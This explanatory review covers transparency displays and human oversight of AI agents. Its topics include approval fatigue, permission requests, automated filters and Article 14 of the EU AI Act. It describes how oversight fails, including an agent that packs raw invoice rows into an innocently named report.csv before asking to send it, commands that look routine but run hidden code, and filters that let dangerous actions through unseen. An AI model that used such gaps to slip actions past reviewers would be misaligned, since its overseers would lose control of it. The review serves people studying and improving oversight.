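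An invented mission shows how extra detail can save work. Each vehicle has three values that should be low: travel time, how easily others can discover it, and fuel use. The mission gives them weights of 45%, 45% and 10%. Vehicle 1 has values of 4, 6 and 5, and vehicle 2 has 5, 6 and 3. Their weighted scores are

vehicle 1: 0.45 × 4 + 0.45 × 6 + 0.10 × 5 = 5.00

vehicle 2: 0.45 × 5 + 0.45 × 6 + 0.10 × 3 = 5.25.

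The software recommends vehicle 1, which has the lower score. But its calculation left out rain on that vehicle's path. The rain adds 1 to the travel time and raises the score to 5.45, so vehicle 2 is better. Without an explanation, the operator has to do both calculations to find the mistake. If the display lists the factors the software used, the operator only has to notice that the rain shown on the map is missing from the list.

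The students faced one decision at a time, whereas an operator supervising a fleet has other machines to watch. At four words a second, a 30-word explanation takes 7.5 seconds to read. In that time, an operator who needs half a second per value could check 15 of the 32 values on the drone dashboard. A long explanation can also cause attentional tunnelling.

The convoy experiments give some evidence that detailed explanations distract operators. When the map showed only the current route and messages were brief, all three groups spotted about 45 threats on the camera feeds. When the map showed both routes and RoboLeader's explanations were longer, the group that saw both the reasons and how old they were spotted significantly fewer threats than the other two groups. Participants did not report a higher workload, so a workload questionnaire alone would have missed this drop in performance.

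### Agreeing more often without catching more errors

An explanation can raise accuracy by helping operators accept good advice, even if they catch no more of the bad advice. Suppose that 75 of 100 recommendations are right. Without explanations, an operator accepts 60 of those 75 and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones, making 75 correct decisions. With explanations, the operator accepts 69 of the right ones and still rejects 15 of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 75% to 84%, but the operator acts on ten wrong recommendations in both cases.

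The 2024 paper describes two earlier experiments with similar results. High transparency made people better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, but mostly because they accepted correct advice more often, and they also became more inclined to agree. The paper also describes a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which transparency led people to reject less of the incorrect advice and made them worse at telling it from correct advice.

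Seeing how a system works can make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its estimate, while others saw only the result. People who saw the workings of a model that used few features were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow it more closely when it was useful. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers think information overload is the likely cause.

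The participants were estimating prices, not supervising a machine, so the size of the effect may be different in a control room. But the experiments show that someone can understand how a model calculates and still fail to ask whether its answer makes sense in an unusual case.

In the 2024 experiment, showing students how confident the software was in each recommendation brought no overall benefit. Of the 131 students, 67 saw whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and the other 64 did not. When the displayed confidence was lower, students were more reluctant to accept the software's advice but no better at judging it. They rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, and they took longer to decide.

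The paper describes a similar problem in McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment on pilots and icing. Pilots who saw the software's current confidence were less likely to follow its advice blindly. However, many disagreed with the advice whenever confidence was low, even though low-confidence advice was sometimes right.

People's opinions of uncertainty information are also a poor guide to its value. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated a display for managing uncrewed vehicles. Showing uncertainty appeared to make the display seem less usable, but operators performed better. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that adding uncertainty information did not increase trust further. That is not necessarily a fault, since operators should sometimes trust a system less when they learn that its conclusions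 are uncertain.

### Nuclear crews and two kinds of automation

Most of these experiments tested students or other volunteers on simplified tasks. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested licensed nuclear power plant crews in three full-plant simulator experiments.

In two of the experiments, the displays showed what automation was doing to individual components, including controllers, protective functions and interlocks. Crews performed better with this information. In the remaining experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures in place of the crew, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Crews did not perform better with these displays.

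An example suggests why detail might help in some cases but not others. An operator tries to open a valve and nothing happens. A small mark beside the valve shows that an interlock is holding it shut because the pressure is too high, so the operator can see the reason without looking elsewhere. When automation carries out a 40-step procedure, the operator has harder questions, such as whether this is the right procedure and whether an earlier step really worked. The operator cannot answer them from a display of completed steps, and the same may be true of a software agent's activity log.

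This explanation remains untested. The experiments changed both the kind of automation and the way the displays presented it, so either could be responsible. Failing to find a benefit is also different from finding harm. Skraaning and Jamieson cautiously conclude that designers should not assume transparency for components will work equally well for automation that acts more like an agent.

### Why two meta-analyses disagree

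Two meta-analyses (statistical combinations of results from multiple studies) appear to disagree about the benefits of transparency. The 2024 paper on transparency and confidence cites *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) among reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher workload. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, part of the research for a 2023 thesis, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

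Both statements can be true. Rajabiyazdi's result means that the ten studies did not establish an average benefit, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The result also concerns comparable studies in general, so differences between the ten studies add to the uncertainty.

Suppose that ten studies find an average improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, but that their results vary widely, with a spread of 0.5. Ignoring the sampling error within each study, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about

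0.3 ± 2.26 × 0.5 ÷ √10 = 0.3 ± 0.36,

or −0.06 to 0.66. The interval includes zero, so a careful researcher cannot conclude that transparency helps on average. If the ten studies had been more alike, with a spread of only 0.2, the interval would be 0.16 to 0.44, and the same average would count as a clear benefit.

Results are likely to vary widely because transparency meant showing a bomb's location in one experiment, the state of an interlock in another and a price formula in another, and some participants had more attention to spare than others. The two meta-analyses also seem to emphasise different outcomes. Accuracy in using advice is a narrower measure than task performance, which can include everything else the operator has to do. An explanation that helps someone judge a route but distracts them from a camera feed could improve their use of advice and worsen their task performance.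 Differences in which studies the researchers included may matter too.

Results are more consistent in a narrower comparison. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined the research group's own experiments with uncrewed vehicles. Higher transparency improved accuracy and trust and reduced decision time and workload. But the experiments came from one group and used one kind of task, so they cannot show whether the benefit extends to a chemical plant.

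### Letting operators choose

It seems sensible to let operators open an explanation when they want it if explanations help in some situations and distract in others. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two studies, in which participants chose vehicles for missions with low transparency, high transparency, or a choice between the two.

When participants could choose, they took the more detailed display for 41% of missions. They chose it more often for missions that seemed difficult, but no more often when the stakes were higher. Having the choice did not make their use of the advice more accurate. High transparency without a choice made people faster but did not improve accuracy either, so these studies were a poor test of whether people can choose the right moments to use a helpful explanation.

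Participants opened explanations when a decision seemed difficult, so they could still miss wrong advice that looked obviously right. If 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and an operator opens 41% of explanations whether or not the advice is wrong, about 12 of the wrong recommendations get no closer look.

*Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) reports that operators did better with a fixed level of automation than when they could choose the level, and that the amount of control they wanted did not necessarily match what they needed. Choosing how much of a task to automate is different from choosing how much explanation to read, but the result is another reason not to leave the design to the operator's preference.

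A display could instead show the explanation only when there is a specific reason to doubt the advice. For drone 3, the software might normally show only "Divert to depot: low battery". If the battery reads 34% but the voltage has fallen much faster than that figure implies, the display could show both readings and mark the conflict. The operator would then have little to read in routine cases, and would see an independent reading when the software's explanation is most likely to be wrong. This works only for conflicts the sensors can reveal, so operators would still need to check some advice that looks sound.

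## Approval requests from software agents

People who supervise software agents also have to check proposals that usually look sound. An agent is a program, typically built on a large language model, that works towards a goal in several steps and chooses its own tools. A coding agent, for example, reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests the result. Before some of these steps, it shows an approval request and waits for a person to permit the action.

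Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent asked for permission once an hour, together they would make about 500 requests a minute.

### Why an agent is harder to watch than a plant

Software agents mostly produce text, including plans, commands, reasoning and reports, rather than the measurements with a known normal range that a plant operator mostly sees. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce this text faster than people can meaningfully review it.

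Software agents' actions also have few physical limits on which to base an alarm. A tank overflows at 100%, so engineers can work back from that level to set an alarm limit. Deleting 40 files could be the cleanup the operator asked for or the loss of a week's work, so the file count doesn't provide a similar limit. Designers can still set some limits, such as a spending cap or a sandbox (an isolated environment that the agent cannot reach beyond). These limit the damage but don't show whether the operator wanted the action.

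The operator is often also the user. Mitchell and colleagues describe people who pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's work and trying to foresee its consequences. A developer, for example, wants to finish the software, and every approval request delays that.

Most approval requests would not qualify as alarms under the process industries' definition, because they signal a normal step rather than an abnormal condition. They can also arrive far more often than alarms should. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Taken literally, that is 360 requests an hour, or 60 times the average alarm rate that the standards recommend.

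### What each display asks of the operator

| Display | What it shows | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval request | The next action, before it happens | Predict its effects and decide whether to allow it |
| Activity log | Every step so far, in order of time | Find the steps that matter and work out how they are connected |
| Summary | A short account of the work | Decide whether to believe it |

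A request can be short and still be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

Other requests look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the operator can spot the problem only by finding out where the file's contents came from.

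An activity log contains the information an operator needs to judge an approval request, but the operator has to find it. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors when the display listed and summarised the agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. Many people don't read the whole log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb.

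A summary is quicker to read, but if the agent wrote it, the operator is relying on the system that needs checking. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by building the summary from a separate record of what the agent did. Their screen shows the operator's original instruction, the exact action, and the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps. In the invoice example, it shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The operator can open the recorded events behind this statement.

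They compared this screen with three others on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s | 27 |
| Exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 s | 32 |
| Exact action, original instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s | 44 |
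| The same facts with a consequence summary | 24% | 86% | 33 s | 43 |

Most of the improvement came from the added information. People also became somewhat more reluctant to approve safe requests, but this does not explain the whole gain, because sensitivity (*d′*), calculated from the group averages, rose from about 1.3 on the first screen to 1.8 on the last.

It is less certain that the summary improved on the log. Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, where a summary should help most, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

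Each participant made only 12 decisions, so the experiment cannot show how carefully someone would read the 200th request. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests would take nearly two hours.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. It resembles alarm fatigue, but instead of failing to respond, the operator allows an action without reading the request.

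Of the 107 software practitioners Salerno and colleagues questioned, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents probably overstated how careful they were. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three of its 16 participants read requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make the requests go away.

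According to usage records in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. This rate alone does not prove fatigue, because most requests are probably for safe commands. If only one action in 100 deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with plans, 39% of which users reject. This suggests that people examine plans more closely, although they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

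Many users avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, describing an Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may be watching the work and intervening instead of approving each step.

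The best evidence that attention declines comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, each tester saw a clearly dangerous command, which could not run, in place of one ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

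The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Differences between testers could also explain part of the decline, if those who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it has an interest in the result.

### When fewer requests might be safer

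If every request uses up some attention, a system that sends every action to a person may be less safe than one that sends fewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes this argument with a computer model. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews, *n*, exceeds a capacity *C*. After that, the chance of catching one is

*r* = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*),

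but never less than 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions, which an automated guard had scored for risk, and varied how many of them the guard sent to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
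|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from modelling, not human trials. Turan states that they follow directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and he did not fit the rate at which they tire to data from real people. The set of actions is also unusual, because he classified 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking. In ordinary work, where nearly all actions are safe, a good filter could remove many more requests without hiding many dangerous actions.

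An invented example is closer to that situation. Suppose that an agent makes 200 requests in a day, two of them dangerous, and that an operator who has to read them all notices half of the dangerous ones. The operator catches

2 × 0.5 = 1.

Now let a filter allow routine actions automatically and send only 40 requests, which on average include 1.8 of the two dangerous ones. If the operator reads these more carefully and notices 90% of the dangerous ones, the number caught is

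1.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.6.

The filter occasionally hides a dangerous action, but the operator's better attention more than makes up for it. This depends on how much attention improves. With this filter, the operator must notice at least 56% of the dangerous requests to match the original result (1 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.56).

Anthropic's testers did much worse than the operator in this example. If people catch 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 requests and 5% afterwards, they catch about 8% over 200 requests, or an average of 0.16 of the two dangerous commands. With 40 filtered requests, they catch 1.8 × 0.17 ≈ 0.31, which is nearly twice as many but still very few. At such low detection rates, the requests must also become easier to judge, or the filter must block the most dangerous actions itself.

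One experiment suggests that people do not automatically review requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. A third had an AI model review the actions.

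Setting rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. But the group that set rules let through 60% of overreaching actions (148 of 245), compared with about 40% for the group that saw a request for every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and personally approved 133 of the 148 actions.

Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't refute the argument about limited capacity. People may have felt protected by the rules and become less cautious about the remaining requests. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the results cannot confirm this explanation.

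### The actions a filter never shows

The strongest reason to distrust a filter is that nobody sees the dangerous actions it lets through. In the invented example, the filter hides one dangerous action every five days on average, and even an alert operator cannot catch it. Hossain and colleagues raise the same concern about their own monitor, which missed 13 of 120 violations. The operator may also get no sign that a filter has begun to fail, because a missed action produces no request.

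Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. These results suggest that a person who approves nearly everything adds little protection, although a rested operator who sees few requests might add more.

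Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the automated check blocked in this test. That figure matters as much as the 89%, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but make the agent useless.

Operators could review a random sample of the actions that the filter allows. In the example, the filter allows about 160 actions a day. If the operator checked eight of these each day, each hidden dangerous action would have a 5% chance of being in the sample. One would turn up about every 100 days. That is far too slow to protect anyone, but the reviews might eventually show how often the filter fails.

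A way to undo an agent's actions would help with every action, including those that nobody reviewed. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing more clearly which actions can be reversed. An operator could then save close attention for those that can't, such as sending an email. About half of their survey respondents already check an agent's work after it finishes, which is reasonable as long as mistakes can still be corrected.

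### What better interfaces can and cannot do

A screen's layout can change what people think their job is. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four design workshops with 12 people who had grading experience. Each participant got 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said the format of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

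Workshop participants designed interfaces on paper. They wanted to understand their role and the AI's weaknesses, make a meaningful contribution and exchange views with others. All four groups looked for ways to concentrate on the most important tests, for example by grouping unusual answers. Two groups deliberately left out a button to accept or reject each test because such a button, like an approval request, invites people to judge every item. The researchers did not test these designs, so the workshops show what participants wanted, but not whether the designs would help them find errors.

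In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) tried similar ideas in a real job. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course, who oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. The tutors read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. They found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback had any effect. In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes.

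| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | Most tutors valued the control and could pick more interesting cases |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Gave tutors a sense of community |
| Comments on tutors' feedback | Useful, but tutors wanted them more often |
| Update to the assistant based on tutors' feedback | Made the purpose of the work clearer, but happened only once |
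| Messages to students | Let tutors respond to specific problems, but students could not reply |
| Saving conversations for later | Tutors discussed it little, though one used it to get advice from colleagues |

Afterwards, all but one of the tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, or how well they understood their task and its effects. The study had eight participants, about three weeks of use and no comparison group, so it is weak evidence that the interface caused the improvement. It also did not measure whether tutors found more of the assistant's mistakes.

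The tutors still could not see what effect most of their feedback had, because the lecturer did not feed it continuously into the assistant. They also still lacked a shared standard for good behaviour, and one noticed that they had judged similar conversations in opposite ways. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and show where tutors disagree, but someone has to decide what the assistant should do.

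The missing standard matters less when a developer supervises an agent on a personal project, because the developer can decide what is acceptable. In a company, two operators might answer the same request differently. A better screen would show them the facts, but the company would still have to decide whether an agent may, for example, delete old customer records.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output, and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse the output.

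Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Faas and colleagues note that Article 14 may apply when AI grades or assesses students. It would usually not apply to an agent that only tidies a developer's files.

The requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as grading students, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

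An approval button lets the operator intervene, but it does little to help them interpret the output or resist the habit of agreeing. Unlike the alarm standards, Article 14 sets no limit on how many requests one person should get.
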